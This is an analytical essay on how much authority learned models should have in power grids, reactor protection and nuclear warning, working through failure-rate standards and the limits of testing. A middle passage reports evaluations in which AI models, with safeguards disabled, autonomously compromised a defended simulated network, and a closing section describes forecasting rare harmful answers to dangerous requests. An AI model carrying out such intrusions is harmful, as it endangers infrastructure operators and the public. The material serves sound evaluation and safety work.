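The complexity of modern grids is a strong reason to put more computing power in the control room, but a much weaker reason to let a trained program operate the breakers. Handling a huge number of possible arrangements doesn't necessarily require a learned model, or one that works in real time. In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026) consider real-time optimisation impractical for operators. Their method picks a small set of good arrangements in advance for different combinations of wind and demand. They report lower generation costs without the risks of live switching decisions.

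### Failing equipment and faster attackers

Transformers often show signs of trouble, such as unusual heat, before they fail. A trained model can compare many readings and detect that a transformer is too hot for the weather and the load, even when no single reading is high enough to set off a fixed alarm. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from a committee of protection engineers, lists a related use, detecting high-impedance faults, as emerging. These faults include fallen lines on dry ground, which may draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect.

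Predicting failures is the easiest use to defend, because a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary inspection. In their joint guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, give a fictional example of a company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25 per cent and cut maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The risk they name is replacing equipment too early. This seems to understate the danger, because a company may save on maintenance partly by inspecting less, and then nobody may notice a fault that the model misses until the generator breaks.

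The evidence on attackers is newer. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, estimates how long a hacking task AI models can complete by themselves, measured by the time a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two newer models were well ahead of that trend. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, but the networks were small and undefended.

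AISI then built a harder network, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. The median successful run with the newer model cost $168.

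Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The tests are good evidence that attacks are becoming cheaper and need less human help, but they did not measure whether a model can act faster than human defenders.

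Real attacks are also changing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Energy companies are badly placed to respond. Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws within hours, but ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes old systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet, some of them difficult to patch.

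Defenders may therefore need software that can spot an intruder and cut off an infected computer within seconds. This is a reason to use AI to defend networks, but not to let it run the pumps. Defensive software can still do damage by disconnecting the wrong machine, because a computer that looks infected may be the one operators use to control a substation. An attacker who worked out what triggers the defence could use it to lock the operators out.

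### What learned models add to the risk

A model learns from past conditions and may become less accurate when conditions change, a problem engineers call drift. A demand forecast based on ten years of records will become less accurate when a town fills with solar panels or a data centre opens. This is awkward for supporters, because rapid change in the grid is one of their main reasons for wanting AI. They can reply that a company can track the model's errors, retrain it, and go back to older software if accuracy falls too far. That works well for demand forecasts, which can soon be checked against actual demand, but less well for rare emergencies, which the model may not face for years.

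A trained model's reasons are also hard to inspect, which makes its errors difficult to diagnose. One reply is that operators can check its output instead. They can run a proposed switching plan through a conventional simulation of the grid's physics to see whether any line would overload, without knowing why the model suggested it. But this only tests what the model proposes, so it would not reveal that the model had missed a failing transformer.

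Models also give attackers new targets, including the training data, the model itself and its connection to the company that hosts it. A utility can reduce this danger by sending sensor data out through a one-way link, so nothing can come back to the equipment. This works for a model that predicts failures, because a person can read the prediction and send a crew. But a model that opens breakers needs a path back to them, and an attacker may be able to use that path.

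Operators may lose the skill of running the system by hand if software usually does it. They would then have to take over when the software had failed, probably in unusual conditions. Regular drills can help, but if the software makes more decisions than people could, even well-practised operators cannot do its job. The manual fallback therefore has to be a simpler way of running the grid. Operators could put the breakers in a standard arrangement, leave wider safety margins and pay power stations to relieve congestion. That would be expensive, as Germany's congestion bill suggests, and it works only if the company has kept enough staff and spare capacity, which managers may be tempted to cut after several years without a failure.

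The last objection is that companies using the same model could all fail at once. Suppose twenty utilities each use a model with a 1 per cent chance of serious failure in any year. On average there will be 0.2 failures a year, whether the models are different or identical. If they fail independently, the chance of three or more failing in the same year is about 0.1 per cent. If all twenty use one supplier's model and a single flaw disables every copy, there is a 1 per cent chance of twenty failures in the same year. A region can cope with one utility in trouble much more easily than with twenty, because its neighbours can help it.

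Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at hospitals and airlines. Utilities could use different suppliers and install updates at different times. Staggering updates would catch a bad one, but not a flaw that every copy has had from the start and that appears only in an exceptional cold spell across the region. Utilities may not know that they share a model, because some manufacturers now build AI into their equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want buyers to demand details of any AI in the equipment.

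Limiting the model's authority, keeping a manual fallback and deploying in stages are reasonable answers to most of these objections, but how well they work depends on what happens in the minutes after the model makes a mistake.

### Where stopping is safe

A safe state is a condition that a system can move into after a failure without causing serious harm. The standard example is the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor, known as a trip. In a common type of reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. Instruments measure power, temperature and pressure, and if enough of the readings cross a limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Losing electrical power to the magnets also drops the rods, so that failure moves the reactor towards a safe state too.

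People accept this automation because shutting down is usually safe and a false trip mostly costs money. The logic is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that an emergency is real, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *L* the cost of failing to act on a real one. Acting is the better choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stops for a day loses about $1 million of electricity, at $40 per megawatt-hour. If a missed emergency could cost $100 billion, shutting down makes sense whenever the probability of a real emergency is above about 1 in 100,000. Engineers can therefore make the shutdown system very sensitive and tolerate the false alarms.

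Even a reactor's safe state depends on other equipment. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and pumps usually have to remove it. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled their backup power and three cores melted. An emergency shutdown also suddenly removes a large power station from the grid, which can cause problems for everyone else who relies on it.

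A power grid has no safe shutdown equivalent to dropping a reactor's control rods. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but shifts its power onto others, which may then overload. Shutting down the whole grid would cut off water pumps, telephones and heating, and restarting it can take hours or days because many power stations need outside electricity to start. A hospital's oxygen supply has a similar problem. Closing a valve may prevent a fire if there is a leak, but if the alarm is false, it cuts off patients' oxygen. Backup cylinders and generators give staff only limited time.

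A nuclear launch is worse still, because no one can recall a missile in flight. In the formula, *C* is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and a state with submarines that can survive an attack loses relatively little by waiting, so the probability needed to justify an automatic launch would be close to certainty.

These differences suggest how much authority a learned model could have in each job.

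| Job | Result of a mistake | Possible retreat | Role for a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failure | A wasted inspection or a missed fault | Routine inspections, if they continue | Monitoring |
| Tripping a reactor | An unnecessary shutdown or a missed emergency | The shut-down state, with cooling | Could add a reason to trip, but never block one |
| Proposing a switching plan | A bad plan on the operator's screen | Reject it | Advising |
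| Switching breakers | An overload that may spread | Reverse the change, if there is time | Acting under supervision, within narrow limits |
| Cutting a hospital's oxygen or power | Immediate danger to patients | Backup supplies, for a while | Advising |
| Launching nuclear missiles | Irreversible | None | None |

A model can be given authority in one direction only, just as a human veto can stop a launch but not start one. If the existing protection system stays in place, a learned model that can only request extra shutdowns cannot prevent a necessary one. It could still cause too many false shutdowns, so operators would have to limit their frequency. A model that could cancel a shutdown would be much more dangerous, even if its overall accuracy were the same.

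### One switching decision, two designs

Suppose a line carrying power from wind farms to a city reaches 105 per cent of its limit on a windy evening. Operators have about fifteen minutes before the line heats up and sags too close to the ground. A trained program finds that moving two lines to the second busbar at a nearby substation would reduce the load on the overloaded line to 90 per cent of its limit.

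In the advisory design, the program shows this plan to an operator. The 2022 AlphaZero paper describes such an assistant. When the simulated grid leaves its safe range, the assistant searches for switching actions that would relieve the problem. It also repeats the control room's usual check on the loss of any one component (the n−1 test). The operator then makes the final decision. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission control room. It gives evidence for and against several options, so the operator has to compare them instead of accepting or rejecting one recommendation.

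In the other design, the program finds the same plan and opens the breakers itself. If the plan is right, this relieves the line several minutes sooner, but the extra speed helps little because the line could have gone fifteen minutes without relief.

Now suppose a faulty sensor reports a third line as connected when a crew has taken it out of service. Both programs propose the same plan, which would overload one of the remaining lines. The operator of the advisory system may remember the crew or telephone the substation, but may also approve the plan without noticing the error, especially if it is the fortieth that evening. The autonomous program changes the breakers at once. A relay disconnects the overloaded line, and the program starts looking for another solution using the same false information. The grid may lose several lines before the operator understands what has happened.

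Engineers could restrict the autonomous version to a few arrangements they have tested, like those Bastianel and colleagues select, and allow only one change every ten minutes. A simpler program could block unsafe commands, an approach called runtime assurance. But if that program relied on the same faulty sensor, it might fail to block the mistake, so it would need an independent measurement, such as the current on the third line.

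Autonomous switching is more useful when an overload leaves thirty seconds to act instead of fifteen minutes, because waiting for an operator to act on advice would take too long. But the AlphaZero paper notes that operators of real grids anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance, which leaves time for advice. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest for sudden problems that fixed relays handle badly. Such problems are likely to be rare, so real examples would be scarce, as they are in nuclear warning.

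PJM (2024), which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, writes that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". A utility could first run the switching program without showing operators its plans, and compare them with what the operators did. It could then let the program advise operators, and later let it make a few reversible changes at one substation. Each stage would reveal common errors before they did much damage. But a year of good advice in ordinary conditions would still be weak evidence of how the program would perform when several lines fail at once.

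## How low the failure rate would have to be

Engineers usually set a reliability requirement by working backwards from the harm. They decide how often an accident could happen before people would refuse to put up with it, count how many times a year the system has a chance to go wrong, and divide:

allowed failure rate per occasion = tolerable accidents per year ÷ occasions per year.

Suppose a waterworks stores chlorine, and about once every two years the pressure in a tank rises dangerously. An automatic valve should then shut off the flow. If the company and its regulator would tolerate one serious leak in 10,000 years, the valve can fail at most once in every 5,000 pressure rises (0.0001 leaks per year ÷ 0.5 pressure rises per year = 0.0002).

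Calculating the required failure rate is easy, but both inputs take judgement. The first is how many failures to tolerate, and engineers cannot calculate how many leaks a town ought to accept. The second is what to count as an occasion on which the system could fail. Industries count very different things, so a failure rate from one may mean little in another.

### What the existing figures count

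IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general international standard for electronic safety equipment. It sorts safety functions, such as closing a valve, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC (1997) set out the failure limits for each level in a draft, and they are still in use.

| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
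|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The chlorine valve belongs in the low-demand column, at SIL 3. The other column is for equipment that runs continuously, such as a controller whose failure would itself cause the accident. Its figures are much smaller because they give the chance of failure in a single hour. A controller that only just reached SIL 4 would fail dangerously about once in 11,400 years. That is similar to the rate for a valve that only just reached SIL 4 and was needed once a year, which would let an accident through about once in 10,000 years.

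Two restrictions in the standard matter for AI. First, nobody may claim that a single system fails less than once in every 100,000 times it is needed, or once in a billion hours, because the IEC considered this the limit for complex electronics. Second, engineers can calculate failure rates only for hardware. For mistakes in the design or software, they have to rely on careful working methods and judgement. Nearly all of a trained model's errors are of this kind, since the chip works correctly and the answer is still wrong. A SIL rating for the computer therefore doesn't indicate how often the model will be wrong.

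Voting on a third edition of the IEC's functional safety standard closed in November 2026. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists a clarification about AI among the changes. A draft from BSI, the British standards body, divides AI software into classes and would require one class to also meet a separate technical specification.

The famous figure of one in a billion comes from civil aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition may occur no more than about once per billion flight hours on average. The limit applies to each condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

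British regulators derived the figure in the 1960s and 1970s, while they were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems. That left one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

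10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The later European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, says the number 100 was chosen "arbitrarily". If a fleet flew 5 million hours a year, one condition exactly at the limit would occur once in 200 years, but 100 of them would cause an accident every two years. The Federal Aviation Administration does not treat the limit as a target for accidents, or as sufficient by itself. Manufacturers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and they cannot rely on a good calculation if experience shows that the failure happens.

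The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets limits on the chance that an American nuclear weapon will detonate by accident. In normal conditions, which include storage, transport and flight, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In a crash, fire or lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. If the conventional explosive goes off at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must stay below one in a million. If all of the roughly 3,700 American warheads were exactly at the limit for normal conditions, the chance that any would ever detonate by accident in those conditions would be about 1 in 270,000.

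These are design requirements, and the United States has kept weapons in service that did not meet them. *Nuclear weapon safety*, a summary of an older expert review, reported that most of the stockpile at the time would need modification and that some weapons lacked the data for a credible analysis. The Department of Defense now states that every warhead complies.

The two main limits, including the one-in-a-billion figure, apply only until the weapon receives the signals that enable it. They do not cover a launch that a president orders because of a false warning, which is the error people fear most from AI in early warning. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) comes closer to covering it, with four standards for whole weapon systems. One requires the armed forces to prevent inadvertent launches but sets no numerical limit. Another forbids deliberate launches except under war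 orders or when "directed by competent authority". A launch ordered in good faith on bad information would arguably satisfy all four.

Electricity planners in much of North America use a far looser convention, one day of shortfall in ten years. They model supply and demand and count the days on which supply would fall short at any point. *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to a 1947 paper and calls the one-day-in-ten-years figure arbitrary. Planners settled on the figure during the 1960s, and later planners mostly took it as given. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011) made it compulsory in annual studies for one large region, and ESIG (2024), a group of grid specialists, notes that billions of dollars of investment depend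 on it.

The one-day-in-ten-years convention counts days with a shortage, however long each shortage lasts, so converting it to 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, is a common mistake. NERC (2021), the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, compares it to counting days of rain, where a day with one wet hour and a day with twelve both count once. A grid that was short of power for 24 hours in ten years could have had shortages on 24 separate days. A "shortage" may also mean that operators used emergency reserves and nobody lost power. The convention covers only whether there is enough supply, so a blackout caused by a wrong switching command would not count.

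| Standard | Limit | Counted per | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 4, low demand | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Time the function is needed | Any calculation of software errors |
| Civil aviation | 1 in a billion | Flight hour, for each catastrophic condition | Accidents that do not start in the aircraft's systems |
| US nuclear weapons, normal conditions | 1 in a billion | Weapon lifetime | A launch ordered on a false warning |
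| US nuclear weapons, accidents | 1 in a million | Accident | The same |
| North American grid supply | 1 day in 10 years | Day with a shortage | Blackouts from switching errors |

### Always and never

The always/never requirement applies to each weapon as well as to the command system. Engineers can come close to meeting both demands inside the weapon, because they can design the signal for a real order to be unlike anything an accident would produce.

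Engineers surround the parts that set off the weapon with a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. The only way through is a switch called a stronglink, which opens for one pattern of long and short pulses and locks if it receives any other. Lightning or static electricity has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing that pattern. A modern weapon has two stronglinks with different patterns. A person must enter one of the patterns, which the weapon cannot store. The other usually comes from a device that senses whether the weapon is following its expected flight path. Engineers also include a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early in a fire or crash. An accident therefore tends to disable the weapon before it breaches the barrier.

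A missile-warning centre has to infer an attack from heat and radar reflections, because an enemy does not transmit a unique code before attacking. A space launch, a fault or a deliberate deception may also produce these signals. Software scores each event and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Better sensors or a better model can reduce both errors, because the scores of attacks and harmless events then overlap less. Even then, someone has to choose the threshold and decide how many false alarms to accept to reduce the risk of missing an attack.

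### What one alarm is worth

How much to trust an alarm depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose one in a million events the software assesses is a real attack, and the software detects 99 per cent of attacks but wrongly raises an alarm for 1 in 10,000 harmless events. These figures are invented, because the real ones are secret or do not exist.

Out of 100 million events, 100 would be attacks, and the software would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be right 99 times in about 10,100, or roughly 1 per cent of the time. In general, if *b* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate,

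probability that an alarm is right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this software as 99.99 per cent accurate, since it classifies nearly all of the harmless events correctly.

The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold, assuming also that the scores of attacks and of harmless events each follow a bell curve of the same width.

| False alarms among harmless events | Attacks detected | Alarms that are right |
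|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 million | 67% | 99% |

The state would have to miss a third of real attacks to make the alarm trustworthy this way. The lower rows are also the least certain, because they depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where nobody has data.

A second sensor is a much better remedy, which is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology. If radar had the same error rates as the infrared satellites and its mistakes were independent of theirs, an alarm from both would be right 99 per cent of the time, and the pair would still detect 98 per cent of attacks. But if whatever causes a false alarm in the satellites also caused one in the radar 1 time in 100, a double alarm would be right only about half the time. Almost all of the benefit comes from the sensors' independence, so using a single AI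 model to interpret both sets of data could destroy much of that benefit.

The assumed rarity of real attacks matters just as much. If a crisis raised the share of real attacks to one in a thousand, a single alarm from the same software would be correct 91 per cent of the time, so an officer is right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis. But nobody can measure that share. Leaders who already expect war will overestimate it, and both sides' exercises and missile movements may create more harmless events that look like attacks.

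An alarm that is right 1 per cent of the time can still be very useful. In the reactor example in the previous section, shutting down made sense if the chance of a real emergency was above about 1 in 100,000, and when this alarm sounds the chance is a thousand times higher than that. The alarm would also be a good reason to wake an officer and check another sensor, but it would be nowhere near enough to justify launching missiles.

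### A budget for wrongful launches

The same division that gave a requirement for the chlorine valve can give one for nuclear warning. Assume that a country has 3,000 false alarms a year and tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that one of them leads to a launch. Then

0.0001 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.00000003,

so no more than about 3 in 100 million false alarms may get past every check. That allowance is for the whole chain from the sensors to the president, and the software would get only a part of it.

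It is debatable whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is tolerable. Over a century it adds up to about 1 per cent, or nearly 9 per cent if all nine nuclear-armed states ran the same risk independently. If an accidental war killed 100 million people, the average toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. If the public would accept only ten deaths a year, the limit would have to be 1 in 10,000,000, the figure Saltini and Pan offered as an example. The failure rate per alarm could then be no higher than about 3 in 100 billion.

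Even the looser allowance is about 300 times stricter than the lowest failure rate that IEC 61508 lets anyone claim for a single system. The IEC did not write the standard for missile warning, but the same reasoning applies. If rejecting a false alarm is the safety function, that function must work every time a false alarm occurs. A program with the lowest failure rate the standard allows would wrongly confirm 1 in 100,000 false alarms, and the remaining checks would have to stop all but 1 in 300 of those.

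The standard lets designers multiply such figures only if the systems are independent, or if an analysis shows that they are close enough to independent. Independent systems must use different methods and technology and be physically separate. They must not share maintenance or test procedures, or any parts or power supplies whose failure could disable them all. Two copies of a model that receive data from the same satellites would fail most of these conditions. An officer who sees only what the model displays would not be much more independent of it than a second copy.

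The requirement also depends on what counts as an alarm. Most of the 3,000 might be so obviously harmless that officers would dismiss them every time. If only three a year were convincing, all the risk would come from those three, and the acceptable error rate for each would be 1 in 30,000. That limit is much less strict, but it applies to alarms that are much harder to judge, and a program that rejected thousands of easy alarms without a mistake could still be dangerously unreliable on these. If AI allowed a warning centre to examine ten times as many events, and alarms rose in proportion, the acceptable error rate for each alarm would fall to a tenth.

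A power grid can tolerate a higher failure rate than nuclear command. Assume that a program makes 40 switching changes a day and that the public would tolerate one major blackout from them in 100 years. Only about 1 in 1.5 million changes could then cause a major blackout, which is about twenty times the rate allowed for each nuclear alarm. Relays and operators can also stop a bad switching command from causing a blackout. If they contained 99 out of 100 errors, the program could make a dangerous mistake in about 1 in 15,000 changes. In nuclear command, no later safeguard can contain the error once the missile has been launched.

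### Better than what?

All these calculations start from a tolerable risk, which governments have mostly not stated for nuclear command. People who discuss AI therefore tend to compare it with perfection or with the people who do the job now.

"Never", taken literally, means a failure rate of zero. None of the standards above requires that, and the present system cannot achieve it either, so a government that insisted on it could end up keeping a worse system. But it is sensible to accept no extra risk where there is no benefit. A state with submarines at sea gains very little from automatic retaliation, so it has no reason to accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of a mistake in exchange.

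The present human system is a more natural benchmark, and there is a precedent in aviation. The Concorde figure was based on the accident rate at the time, and regulators allowed new systems a share of that rate. They could do this because aircraft had flown millions of hours and crashes are hard to hide.

Nuclear warning has no comparable record. No country has launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm in the roughly 65 years since the first missile-warning radars entered service. But even if the risk had been 4.5 per cent every year, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of 65 years without such a launch. The record therefore cannot rule out that the risk from a human system is hundreds of times higher than the 1 in 10,000 in the example. The record is also subject to selection bias, because few people might have survived such a launch to record it.

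The known false alarms are not enough to calculate how often people make mistakes when handling them. Governments have kept many others secret, so outsiders don't know the total, and the published cases are mostly the dramatic ones. The error rate must also vary with the hour, the training, the political situation and how convincing the alarm is, so no single figure would describe it. There is no data on how often crews would dismiss a real attack, because none has ever faced one. Exercises can supply some numbers, but people may behave differently if they know or suspect that they are in an exercise.

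Even a well-measured human error rate would be too low a standard. Suppose officers working alone would accept 1 in 100 convincing false alarms and a program working alone would accept 1 in 1,000. If both had to agree and their mistakes were independent, only 1 in 100,000 would get through. Replacing the officers with the program would therefore make accepted false alarms ten times rarer than they are now, but a hundred times more common than if both had to agree.

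That gain could easily disappear. If the officers came to trust the program and caught only half of its mistakes, 1 in 2,000 false alarms would get through, hardly better than the program alone. Requiring agreement also makes missing a real attack more likely. If the officers and the program each recognised 99 per cent of real attacks, they would agree on only about 98 per cent. The missed attacks matter most to a state that could not retaliate later.

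The fairest benchmark for AI in warning and most advisory work is the best available combination of people and machines. The options considered should include ones without AI, such as a second radar, clearer displays or more time. Otherwise a supporter could compare a new AI system with tired officers using old screens, and credit the model with improvements that better screens alone would have brought. Aviation already judges people and machines together to some extent. The Federal Aviation Administration wants manufacturers to consider the errors that crews can reasonably make after a failure, and whether the crew would notice the fault.

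To show that a system meets this benchmark, a developer has to measure how often the officers catch the particular mistakes the model makes, not just score the model and the officers separately. That rate can change as the officers get used to working with the model.

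## What testing, redundancy and proof can show

Once a regulator has set a tolerable failure rate, a developer has to show that the software meets it. Developers can run the software many times and count the failures, but this would take thousands of years for the strictest rates in the previous section. They therefore also use backup systems, mathematical proof and simple programs that can overrule complicated ones.

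### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a program passes *n* trials in a row, and each trial had the same unknown chance *p* of failing, whatever happened in the others. The probability of passing them all was (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper limit on *p*, statisticians ask how large it could be before such a clean record became a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

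For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Under the rule of three, if a program completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 such trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails less than once in 100 trials. The true rate may be much lower, because the trials rule out only rates above the limit. A single failure in *n* trials would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

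Demonstrating the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. The table applies the same rule to the other worked examples.

| Requirement | Failure-free trials needed | Time to collect them in service |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine valve: 1 failure in 5,000 pressure rises | 15,000 | 30,000 years, at one every two years |
| Grid switching: 1 dangerous mistake in 15,000 changes | 45,000 | 3 years, at 40 a day |
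| Nuclear warning: 1 false alarm in 30 million gets through | 90 million | 30,000 years, at 3,000 a year |
| Aircraft system: 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years on one machine |

Engineers can test the valve in about ten days instead of 30,000 years by putting it on a test rig and raising the pressure once a minute. The switching program could run silently beside the operators for three years while engineers checked its proposals, but the other two are much harder to test.

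In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated in 1993 how long it would take to test an aviation system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten. Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't make the testing time practical either. Butler and Finelli took six programs whose failure rates had fallen with each repair and assumed that the improvement would continue at the same pace. Finding the last bug that mattered would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

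Their results are more encouraging for slow systems. Flight-control software may read its sensors ten times a second. If a system received only one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take 1.3 years instead of a million. At that speed, a computer could process the 90 million nuclear alarms in about 104 days. But the testers would need 90 million realistic alarms and the right answer to each.

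Cheap computing has made such simulated tests much easier since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and the program that marks the answers. If the marking program wrongly passes one failure in a thousand, for example, a clean record of any length could hide failures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that showing such high reliability this way is very difficult.

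### Trials that resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a representative sample of the inputs the program will receive in use. Suppose a program handles ordinary inputs perfectly but gets half of all crisis inputs wrong, and one input in 10 million comes from a crisis. A million randomly chosen trials would probably include no crisis inputs, so the program would pass every one. The rule would then put its failure rate below 3 in a million. That bound would be correct, since the average rate is 1 in 20 million, but a president in a crisis could not rely on it, because the program gets half of those inputs wrong.

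Testers can include more crises if they have examples. For nuclear warning there are no real attacks to include, so 90 million simulated alarms would only support a claim about the simulator's version of an attack. Power grids are easier to simulate, because engineers know the equations for current flow and can model the loss of any combination of lines. They are less able to simulate a relay that somebody set wrongly years ago, or what operators in three control rooms will do when they cannot reach each other. Large collapses often involve such hidden faults and operator decisions, and are so rare that the grid may change a great deal between them.

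The trials also have to be independent. If a classifier always gives the same output for the same input, testing it a thousand times on one recorded launch counts as one trial.

Retraining also limits how much evidence of a model's reliability can build up. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that a repair can introduce a new fault, so strong evidence requires a long run without failure after the last repair. Retraining can change all of a model's internal numbers at once, so a utility that retrains its model every year to keep up with drift may never have more than a year of evidence about the version in use.

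### What past experience can add

Developers seldom start in complete ignorance. They may have built similar programs before, or used methods with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini represented such beliefs as probabilities and calculated how much a test should change them. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for *t₀* hours without failing has a

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

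chance of running for another *t* hours. After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 1 in 1,000.

An observer who began with more faith in the program could reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that faith. In one example, an engineer sees the program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, the engineer must have put the chance at 46 per cent before the test began.

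A good record with earlier projects gives only limited assurance about a new one. If a team's last ten systems all met their targets, and nothing else is known about the team, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target, which may be one failure in a billion hours. This estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. This matters for trained models because a new version may behave quite differently from its predecessor, even if the same company built both by nearly the same method.

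How low a failure rate a developer can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. People often cite the 1993 paper as proof that nobody can ever show a rate better than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but Littlewood and Strigini deny in their 2011 article that they set any such limit. They also found that requirements had become stricter faster than the means of checking them had improved. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier.

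### How close a model came to failing

A pass-or-fail count doesn't show how close the program came to failing. Testers can often recover some of this information from a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every word it might write. A model that refused a dangerous request may still have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures that had not yet occurred. They wrote many requests for, say, instructions for making chlorine gas, and estimated each request's chance of getting a harmful answer. They called the highest chance among *n* requests *Q*(*n*), and found that −log *Q*(*n*) tended to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* was multiplied by ten.

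Suppose the worst request in 100 gets a harmful answer one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 gets one 1 time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its previous size. Shrinking it by the same factor again gives 2.67, so the worst request in 10,000 should get a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. The developer could therefore foresee the danger after 1,000 requests, even if none of them had produced a harmful answer.

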